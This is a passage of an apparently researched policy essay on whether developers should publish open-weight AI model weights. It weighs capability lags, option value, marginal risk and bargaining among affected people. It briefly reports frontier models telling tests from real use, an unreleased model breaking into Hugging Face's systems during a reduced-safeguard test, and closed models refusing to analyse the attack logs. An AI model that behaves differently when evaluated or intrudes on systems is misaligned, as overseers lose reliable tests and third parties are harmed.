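The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind on biology tasks as well as hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the closed models scored from 91 to 96 percent. But that exam also covers physics and chemistry, and it tests knowledge rather than the ability to guide laboratory work. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but recorded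 only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct.

In late 2024, AISI first saw models write workable instructions for biology experiments, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report estimates that open models generally lag the frontier by four to eight months. If biology followed the same pattern, open-weight models reached that level sometime in 2025. In one AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

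### Why an average can miss a sudden jump

An average combines skills that improve at different speeds, and a dangerous skill may go from useless to useful within a few months. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too. While every model scored zero, the test could not show which was closest to succeeding.

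Some jumps in capability come from small gains in reliability at each step of a long task. If an attack has *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability *pⁿ*. For 32 steps, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the chance of complete success from about 3 percent to 52 percent. A test that averages performance over single steps would show a modest improvement, while the number of successful attacks would rise about fifteenfold. This calculation simplifies real attacks, in which some steps are much harder than others and a model can often retry.

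Open-weight models can also trail much further in one skill than they do on average. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 produced none of the most severe kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. Distillation may explain the shortfall, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This may be because closed providers block many hacking requests, which leaves a distiller with few good examples to copy.

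A lag measured this way also leaves out any advance that nobody has matched yet. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched neither by July, so the estimate of 4 to 7 months came only from comparisons with older, weaker models. AISI therefore declined to use it to predict when open-weight models would match the April jump. Even if the average lag stays at five months, some capabilities will spread sooner, so defenders who plan to be ready in five months will sometimes be late.

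### What the months are worth

A delay reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. Suppose attackers with a new capability cause 10 units of damage a month until defenders finish protecting themselves, which takes *P* months. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the total damage is 10 × *P*. If it withholds them, attackers get the capability *L* months later from another model. Defenders who start immediately then reduce the total to:

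10 × max(0, *P* − *L*)

With a lag of five months, a bank that needs four months to prepare avoids all 40 units of damage, while a hospital that needs 24 months still suffers 190 units instead of 240. If either starts preparing only when attackers get the capability, it suffers the full damage five months later than it would have without the lag. The difference between banks and hospitals is realistic. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

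Defenders also have to know what to prepare for. They learn more if the developer gives them early access to the withheld model or tells them which flaws it has found. A developer that keeps both secret delays attackers but gives defenders little information to prepare with.

Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models moot. AISI's later results support the claim that such capabilities spread, but Mythos 5 was about five months old when an open-weight model first matched it on AISI's networks. The restriction was worthwhile for organisations that could fix their systems in that time.

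A mid-ranked developer delays the spread of capabilities much less by withholding its model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. About six weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on hacking tests run by AISI and CAISI. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, it would have delayed public access to that level of hacking ability by about six weeks at most, unless Moonshot had also withheld Kimi K3.

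## Weighing a release that cannot be undone

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. In the 1970s, economists studying the destruction of wild land worked out the value of keeping such a choice open.

### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both found that a planner who compares only the average gains from building and preserving will build too often. Preserving the forest now leaves both choices open for later, when the planner may know more. The gain from keeping them open is the option value of waiting, and it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. OECD's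 *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and delay brings new information.

Suppose a release brings society 10 units of benefit a year for two years. With probability 0.2 the model is dangerous and also does 80 units of harm in the second year. One year of testing would reveal whether it is. Releasing it now is worth:

2 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4

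This is more than nothing, so a planner who had to approve or forbid the release forever would approve it. If the developer tests the model first, society loses the first year's benefit, but the developer then publishes only a safe model. Waiting is worth:

0.8 × 10 = 8

Suppose instead that the developer could release the model now and withdraw every copy after a year. Society would gain 10 in the first year and, on average, 8 in the second, because the developer would withdraw a dangerous model before it did any harm. Releasing now would be worth 18. The benefits and the danger are the same as before, so waiting was the better choice in the earlier case only because the release could not be undone.

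Waiting is worthwhile only if the tests are informative. If a year of testing revealed nothing, the developer would face a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 16, so it would not publish, and society would get 0 instead of the 4 from releasing now. Unreliable tests also reduce the value of waiting. If they miss a dangerous model with probability *m*, waiting is worth 8 − 14*m*, which is better than releasing now only if *m* is below 2/7. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such misses more likely.

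Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for gradual choices whose benefits rise linearly. Economists have since debated how far the result extends, and Narain, Hanemann and Fisher conclude in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that exceptions are rare. Publishing a given set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original proof covers it well.

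Delay can also do permanent damage. If the model would help doctors diagnose a disease, some patients it could have saved may die during the year of testing. In the example, releasing now becomes the better choice if the first year's benefit is above 14 instead of 10.

### When a rival may publish first

Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model after a year with probability *q*, whether or not it is dangerous. Society then gets the second year's benefit of 10 and the expected harm of 16, a net loss of 6, even though the first developer waited. Waiting is now worth:

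(1 − *q*) × 8 + *q* × (−6) = 8 − 14*q*

Testing for a year beats releasing now only if *q*, the chance that a rival appears within that year, is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by about half a year, so the chance of a rival there is much higher than that. A developer acting alone therefore has a weak case for a year of testing, but may have a good case for a few weeks of it.

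If the rival waited too, *q* would be zero and waiting would again be worth 8. The option value still exists for society, but neither developer can preserve it alone. They may not want to either, because a developer that collects the 10 a year itself and pays for none of the harm earns 20 by releasing now and at most 10 by waiting.

### Whom withholding delays

The example treats attackers and defenders alike, but some people can get around a restriction more easily than others. A state agency might steal the weights or distill the hosted model long before a small hospital finds a legal substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. In its analysis, the developer can offer only hosted access, give selected defenders the model before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards,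 or publish it at once with minimal restrictions.

Commey considers three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can remove safeguards and search for substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random time, which in Commey's main example averages 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders. After one year, the attackers have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders have a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability at that point. But opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they gain nearly all of the model's capability from a release.

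Commey measures the attackers' advantage as a gap:

Δ = Δ₀ + *uX* − (*v* + *ηn*)*Y*

Here Δ₀ is the gap at the start. *X* becomes 1 when sophisticated attackers get the capability, and *Y* becomes 1 when defenders do. The direct gains to each are *u* and *v*. The term *ηn* is the extra protection that comes from having many defenders, who look after different software in different places: *n* is how many the policy reaches and *η* how much they add. Harm grows faster than the gap. The total value of a policy is:

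*W* = ∫ exp(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

The integral adds up all future benefits *b*, such as privacy and competition, minus expected harm *H*, which includes opportunistic misuse. The discount rate *ρ* makes later years count less. *I* is a one-time deduction for lasting losses, mainly those that occur because nobody can recall the weights.

Giving defenders a head start works only if they put protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *d* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *a*, and the period lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is:

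*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*d* + *a*)*τ*))

In the main example, defenders need slightly less than five months on average, so a one-year head start succeeds 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the same head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it forever barely helps. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches.

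Commey calculated the value of each policy in the main example, then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Value in the main example | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

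With the other inputs at their main values, minimal restrictions are best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards would hinder honest users and prevent little misuse. At moderate levels of misuse, release with safeguards is best because the safeguards deter casual attackers, even though experts can remove them. When misuse is more harmful, it is best to give defenders the model first. Delaying wider release prevents substantial harm, but so many defenders need the model that keeping it closed forever would do too much harm. Permanent hosted access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

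Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges used. Hosted access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 percent when they are wide. The best head start in the main example is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation. Commey also discounts the future at 35 percent a year without testing other rates. At that rate, harm two years away counts half as much as harm today, which makes any delay look valuable.

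A more basic limitation is that nobody in Commey's model learns whether the AI model is dangerous. The developer commits to a policy at the start, and irreversibility enters only as a fixed cost, so the results leave out the option value of waiting for more information. Including that value would strengthen the case for hosted access and for giving defenders a head start, because under either policy the developer could still cancel the public release if evidence of danger emerged.

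### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a planner who does learn over time. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology might cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot then switch back. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster will come, but worries less with every quiet year. If *p* is the planner's estimate of the probability and *λ* is the rate at which a real disaster would arrive, then:

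d*p*/d*t* = −*λp*(1 − *p*)

In their numerical example, *p*, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first and adds the others as the estimate falls. The example assumes that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, a disaster costs each affected sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

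Faster growth is a reason for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich, if all goes well, that a few years' delay matters relatively little. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the uses that harm the public most can be very profitable.

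The 40- and 60-year figures depend on rough guesses, so they are not a timetable for AI. Still, gradual adoption lets people learn while most of the economy can still turn back. Publishing a powerful model's weights makes this hard, because people in every sector and country can get them on the same day. A government can tell its hospitals to wait before using the model, but scammers will use it right away.

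Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans finds that if people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. People can learn a great deal from using open-weight models but can do very little to reverse their adoption, so Gans's argument only partly supports releasing them.

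*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both use and waiting. It concludes that a regulator should cap how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. A provider could obey such a cap on a hosted service by admitting users gradually. A developer of open-weight models can at least publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement (Commey).

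### Benefits to people outside the deal

In the calculations so far, the benefit of release is just a number, and supporters of open release think their opponents set it too low. On 24 July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models, 25 organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Many of them sell chips, computing services or applications, so they profit when models are cheap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and loses business when free ones improve, replied on 27 July.

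The signatories argue that open-weight models create economic competition among developers, cloud companies and applications. This can lower prices even for people who never use such a model, because a closed provider has to charge less when customers have a good alternative. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, compares them to Linux, a free operating system on which companies built Android and much of cloud computing. Dean Ball of OpenAI objects that open-weight models discourage investment in the frontier. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for a better model if the improvement is worth the price. This only partly answers the objection, because a developer whose advances others copy within months may not recover its training costs, even if its customers valued the model highly.

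Open weights also spread power more widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud centres with the chips needed for AI in only 30 countries, with nearly half of the centres in China and the United States. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own language and laws without sending citizens' data abroad. This privacy benefits patients and taxpayers, who did not choose the model themselves.

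Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards services nobody supervises. As evidence, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace rules, but not whether restricting open weights would increase the total danger. Gomes accepts that the freedom these countries gain is inseparable from the freedom to remove safeguards.

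Open-weight models are also safe from a shutdown like the one in June 2026. Companies would build less on a model that someone could withdraw. A reversible release might therefore bring less than 10 a year, and the figure of 18 in the earlier example is probably too high.

Independent researchers gain as well, because they can examine the weights, modify them and publish what they find without the developer's permission. The signatories expect this openness to make AI safer, as they say it made open-source software safer. The comparison works for flaws that hurt a model's own users, who will want the corrected version, but less well for dangerous abilities, because attackers can keep using the old version.

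Amodei agrees with much of the letter, rejects a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. Economists use this term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. The people who benefit from such models are as scattered as the possible victims of a dangerous release, so they would find it just as hard to join a negotiation with the developer.

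### Attackers and defenders in computer security

The signatories say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei, who wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

An incident in July 2026 supports the signatories' argument. During an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with closed commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

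Commey warns against reading too much into this case. Nobody tested how often closed models refuse such work, or how much GLM-5.2 helped. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that organizations keep a vetted model of their own in reserve. A closed provider could also have given verified emergency teams special access, which would have solved this problem without a public release.

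Special access would not reach everyone who needs protection. Stout points out that a subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, and that the US defence research agency DARPA released the AI security tools from one of its competitions as open source. But tools built for defence differ from a general model, which attackers can use as effectively as defenders.

In computer security, a single correction can protect every user who installs it, which gives defenders a large advantage. But finding an attack often takes less work than checking and distributing all the corrections. If attackers need six months on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and the head start has no fixed end, Commey's formula gives a company that needs one month on average to protect itself an 86 percent chance of finishing first. A company that needs two years on average has only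 a 20 percent chance. Broad access probably helps defenders who can install corrections quickly, while slower ones face more capable attackers before they are ready.

### Attackers and defenders in biology

Amodei expects attackers to have a much larger advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy. Defence could take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A model can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

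Publishing the weights also does less for defenders in biology than in computer security. Relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, so a provider could vet each one and give it access individually. If the laboratories need three years on average to prepare a defence and attackers need one year to find a substitute, even an unlimited head start would let the laboratories finish first only 25 percent of the time. Withholding one model would therefore not be enough unless other developers withheld theirs too.

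Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should settle. Attackers also need laboratory skill and equipment, which a model cannot fully replace. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software project Drupal, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that as of July 2026 there was no public evidence of an open-weight model making mass-casualty harm much easier, but he expected that one eventually would. The claim that broad access favours defenders has some support in computer security but very little in biology, where a mistake could kill far more people.

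### Marginal risk

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it is clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country.

The first question is how much risk a release adds to what is already possible, known as its marginal risk. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate to the danger. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one protects almost nobody. But Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The added risk also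 varies between users, as in Commey's model.

Small increases in risk can add up across releases. If each release raises expected harm by 5 percent over what came before, 15 releases will double it, although every developer can truthfully report a small increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two ways to choose the starting point. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, such as one with 2023 technology, or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second approach, each dangerous release makes the next one look safer. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries instead check the remaining risk against fixed criteria.

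The increase can also be sudden. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, warns that one company's decision to weaken its safeguards could lead many others to weaken theirs at the same time.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to the concept of marginal risk because it can excuse unacceptable risks. The post imagines three developers, each with an independent risk of 80 percent. If these are risks of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one developer does so is 99.2 percent. With only two of the developers, it would still be 96 percent, so each can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

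Each developer would be right about its own contribution, and stopping just one would achieve little. A government that asks Buytaert's two questions about each developer separately will probably answer no and allow all three releases, even though both answers are yes when the questions are asked about all three together.

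## Why many affected people cannot easily bargain together

Suppose a release is worth 50 million to a developer and costs each of 100 million people an expected 1, for example through a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 to fraud. The expected harm totals 100 million, which is 50 million more than the release is worth. If the developer has the right to release, each person at risk could pay it 0.60 not to. The developer would receive 60 million instead of 50 million, and each person would pay 0.60 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

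Somebody has to contact people, explain the offer and sign a contract with each of them. If that costs 2 per person, reaching everyone costs 200 million, which is twice the total harm. Reaching fewer people doesn't help, because each person costs 2 to reach and will contribute at most 1. The deal becomes possible only if the cost falls below 0.50 per person.

### Free riders and holdouts

Suppose that contacting people and signing contracts costs nothing. An organiser asks everyone for 0.60 and promises a refund if the total falls short of 50 million, so about 83 million people have to sign. Someone who refuses keeps the 0.60 and is just as safe if enough others sign. A person's signature changes the outcome only if the others are exactly one signature short. The chance of that is about 1 in 9,300, even if each person is just likely enough to sign that the expected total equals the target.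 Signing then has an expected benefit of about 0.0001 and an expected cost of about 0.30. A person who cares only about their own money will therefore not sign, and if most people reason this way, the release goes ahead.

The organiser could make every signature necessary by cancelling the deal unless all 100 million people sign. But if each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing or missing the message, the chance that everyone signs is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

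Giving each person the right to forbid the release works well in the original example, since a developer who gains 50 million cannot pay for 100 million of harm and so does not release. But it can create the opposite problem, blocking a release that could leave everyone better off. Suppose the release is worth 150 million. The developer could pay everyone 1.20 and keep 30 million. Because a single refusal blocks the release, however, each person has a reason to hold out for more. If everyone demands 1.60, the total is 160 million and the developer gives up. One person who refuses at any price also blocks the release.

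Free riding therefore allows harmful releases, and holdouts block beneficial ones. With so many people involved, the outcome depends on who starts with the right to decide on release, even when negotiation is free.

### People who cannot take part

Many of those at risk could not join the negotiation. A developer in one country may be unable to enforce a contract with someone in another. Most legal systems don't let young children bind themselves to a contract. Their parents can decide for them, but a parent who needs money now may accept a small payment for a risk the child will bear for decades. People not yet born can neither pay nor consent, although copies of the weights may still exist when they are born.

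If 60 million of the 100 million people are absent for such reasons, the other 40 million will pay at most 40 million to stop a release worth 50 million, so the release goes ahead even if everyone present bargains perfectly. If those present have the right to forbid the release, the developer can buy their consent for slightly more than 40 million, and the absent would still bear 60 million of harm. A government could represent the absent and pay on their behalf from taxes or borrowing, but that would not be a private bargain.

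### Why people misstate their losses

People also differ in how much they would lose, and an organiser cannot observe this. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a group that can accept a proposal only if everyone agrees. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from the proposal, and this amount is independent of everyone else's. They proved, under very mild conditions, that the chance of the group accepting an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. They also constructed an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that accepting would be efficient.

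*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains the result with a factory that has the right to pollute a town. A fair scheme would ask the residents who suffer most to pay most, so each resident is tempted to claim they suffer little. The lie saves the resident money but makes it more likely that the town will raise too little to pay the factory. As the town grows, one resident's lie puts the deal at less risk but saves just as much money, so eventually everyone understates their loss.

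The size of the problem is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let people's losses from a release be spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that the average is still 1, and let the developer's price be 0.50 a head. If *v* is a person's loss, *F*(*v*) is the share of people who lose less than *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the density of people at *v*, then that person effectively adds this much to the fund:

*ψ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*) = 2*v* − 2

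Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, use this standard formula. The part subtracted from *v* is the discount that the organiser must give to people with larger losses, who could otherwise pretend to lose only *v*. The average of *ψ* over the whole population is zero. A scheme that nearly always goes ahead therefore raises almost nothing, and the organiser can cover the price only by calling off the deal unless people report unusually large losses. The best possible voluntary scheme does this as rarely as it can:

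| People in the group | Chance that a deal is worth making | Highest chance of a voluntary deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.002% |

These figures depend on some people losing almost nothing. If everyone were known to lose at least 0.50, the organiser could charge each person that amount, and nobody could plausibly claim to lose less. But people disagree widely about how dangerous open-weight models are, and some expect to gain from them.

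When the residents have the right to clean air and the factory must compensate each of them, the residents overstate their losses instead. Neeman cites a 1989 analysis in which Rafael Rob found that as the town grows, the claims become too large for the factory to pay and still make a profit.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

Xi and Xie point out that Mailath and Postlewaite assume a cost that rises in proportion to the number of people. Hellwig (2003) proved that when the cost stays fixed, a growing group gets closer to the efficient outcome. A fixed cost seems to fit a release better, since a developer gives up the same 50 million however many people are at risk.

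But the group would have to be enormous. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2, an organiser can expect to collect at most about 0.46 × √*n* from *n* people, or about 4,600 from 100 million people and 41,000 from 8 billion. Voluntary payments might persuade a hobbyist to hold back a model, but not a company that expects to earn 50 million.

The assumption that people's values are independent is harder to defend. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists' reports of the damage changed many people's opinions of the factories at once. Evidence about an AI model would similarly change many people's opinions of it. A mediator can then use everyone else's claims to judge whether one person's claim is plausible. Pesendorfer proved that with many people, the mediator can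 reach the efficient outcome while breaking even on average.

However, the payments in Pesendorfer's scheme would be hard to make. In the simplest version, each person loses either 0 or 1, and the cheapest scheme compensates those who lose 1 only if everybody reports losing 1. Suppose the share of people who would lose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In a group of 100 million, someone who would lose 1 should then expect everyone else to report the same with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. To give that person one unit of expected compensation, the mediator would have to promise about 50 million, and it would have to pay that amount to all 100 million people at once. Pesendorfer acknowledges that the mediator's income and spending could swing widely. If the mediator has to balance its budget every time, some chance of a deal remains, but Pesendorfer does not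 show that full efficiency is possible.

Neeman tries to balance the two temptations by dividing the right. The factory may produce up to a certain level without permission, and any resident may forbid it to produce more. Since residents would pay for cuts below that level and receive money for increases above it, a well-chosen level gives them less reason to lie in either direction. A mediator can then often arrange an efficient voluntary deal, and where this fails, slight coercion is enough. A range of levels works, so the legislature doesn't need to find the perfect one.

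A similar rule for AI might let developers publish models below some capability threshold and require consent above it. But Neeman's factory can produce any amount between zero and full production, while a developer either publishes a given set of weights or doesn't. A legislature would also have to set the threshold before any private bargaining could start.

### Deciding whether to join

Even if everyone shared all their information, people might still stay out of the negotiation. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, divide bargaining into two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and the participants then bargain without friction. In a simple model of a public good, they found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one.

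In the original example, everyone loses 1 from the release, and everyone knows it. Suppose the developer's price is half a unit below 50 million, so participants will pay it if at least 50 million of them join. If more join, any one of them can leave without endangering the deal, and saves money by leaving. If exactly 50 million join, each is essential, so nobody leaves. They pay to stop the release, which protects the other 50 million people for free. But the participants together gain only 0.50, or 0.00000001 each. If the trouble of reading the invitation outweighs that gain, they are better off not taking part.

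Dixit and Olson conclude that some form of coercion is needed to restore efficiency. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, from *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties who can make contracts always reach an efficient outcome, but three or more may not if they can stay out of the negotiations. One participant could offer to pay everyone's costs of joining, but *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) shows that this offer must also be negotiated, which creates new costs that someone must pay in advance.

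People in experiments cooperate more than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had volunteers play the two-stage game. Outcomes were not fully efficient, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than the theory predicts, especially in the larger groups. Some people evidently join even when they would gain more by staying out. But a laboratory group is tiny compared with the population at risk from a powerful model, and its members know that a negotiation is taking place.

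### Firms that would all gain from restraint

A small group can fail too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled firms that replace workers with AI. The externality they study is lost demand, not catastrophe. Laid-off workers have less to spend, which hurts every firm in the industry, while the firm that laid them off keeps the whole saving in wages. If *m* of the industry's *N* firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each automates this share of its tasks:

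*α* = (*s* − *mℓ*/*N*) / *k*

Here *s* is the saving on each automated task, *ℓ* is the demand lost across the industry, and *k* measures how quickly AI becomes harder to integrate as a firm automates more. A firm acting alone has *m* = 1.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers who spend half their income on the industry's goods and recover 30 percent of lost wages. With the wage and *k* both set to 1, *s* is 0.70 and *ℓ* is 0.35. When each firm decides alone, it automates 65 percent of its tasks. All seven would earn the most if each automated only 35 percent.

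On a scale where each firm's extra profit from automation is 100 under a full agreement, it is about 27 without any agreement. If one firm stays out while the other six cooperate, the six automate 40 percent and earn about 78 each, while the outsider automates 65 percent and earns about 149. So each firm would like the others to sign but would rather not sign itself.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that many firms are involved and that a firm cannot easily see how much its rivals have automated. They also argue that layoffs are hard to reverse, so punishing a firm for breaking its promise comes too late. They conclude that the main obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This is partly a matter of definition, because economists often count monitoring and enforcement as transaction costs. But the outsider's 149 supports their conclusion, since even perfect enforcement of signed agreements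 would not make the seventh firm sign.

The comparison with open-weight models is imperfect. These firms mostly hurt one another, while most victims of a dangerous release would have no connection to the AI industry. Partial agreement also helps much more among these firms, since six of them cooperating come close to the best level of automation. With open-weight models, a single developer outside an agreement could release the kind of model that all the others withheld.

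### AI agents as negotiators

The best reply to all this is that negotiation may soon take very little time, effort or money. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that knows what they value and bargains for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes a high price for letting a diesel truck use their street, and the truck's agent pays the fee or takes another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution.

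Others expect a similar change. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), argue that AI agents will greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also expect agents to make it easy to find out what people want, which could make some previously theoretical market designs practical. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

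If agents reduced the cost of reaching each person from 2 to 0.01, contacting all 100 million people would cost 1 million, far less than the 50 million the deal would save. This would remove the first obstacle. Agents could also translate between languages, explain risks their owners had never heard of, and notice offers their owners would have missed. Krier suggests public vouchers so that poor people can have an agent too.

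Platforms may not let costs fall that far. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild warns that platforms could restrict how outside agents communicate with their services, because customers who cannot easily leave are profitable. Rothschild also notes that mistakes are more serious when an agent commits its owner to a deal than when it only gathers information. A commenter on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, expects bottlenecks as bargaining increases and thinks fairly large intermediary institutions will have to negotiate for many people at once.

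### Bargaining clubs and option fees

One of Krier's two main answers to holdouts is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal succeeds, every member receives the same amount. Krier argues that members will report honestly, since a high figure does not increase their payment and might cause the deal to fail.

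Bargaining through a club works better for a street than for a country. In the earlier example, the release is worth 150 million and losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If every member has to agree and all receive the same payment, that payment must satisfy the member who loses the most, which is close to 2. The developer would owe almost 200 million, more than the release is worth, so it would abandon the release even though the harm is only 100 million. If the club instead accepts the average loss of 1, the release goes ahead, but half the members receive less than they lose. The club can outvote those members, but then they have not agreed to the bargain voluntarily.

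Krier's second answer is an option fee, a regular charge equal to a percentage of the price a person demands. The fee would discourage bluffing by making it expensive to name an absurd price, but people who really stand to lose a great deal would have to pay it too. Holdouts also have no reason to join a club that imposes the fee, so somebody would have to make it compulsory, which brings back the coercion that Dixit and Olson thought necessary.

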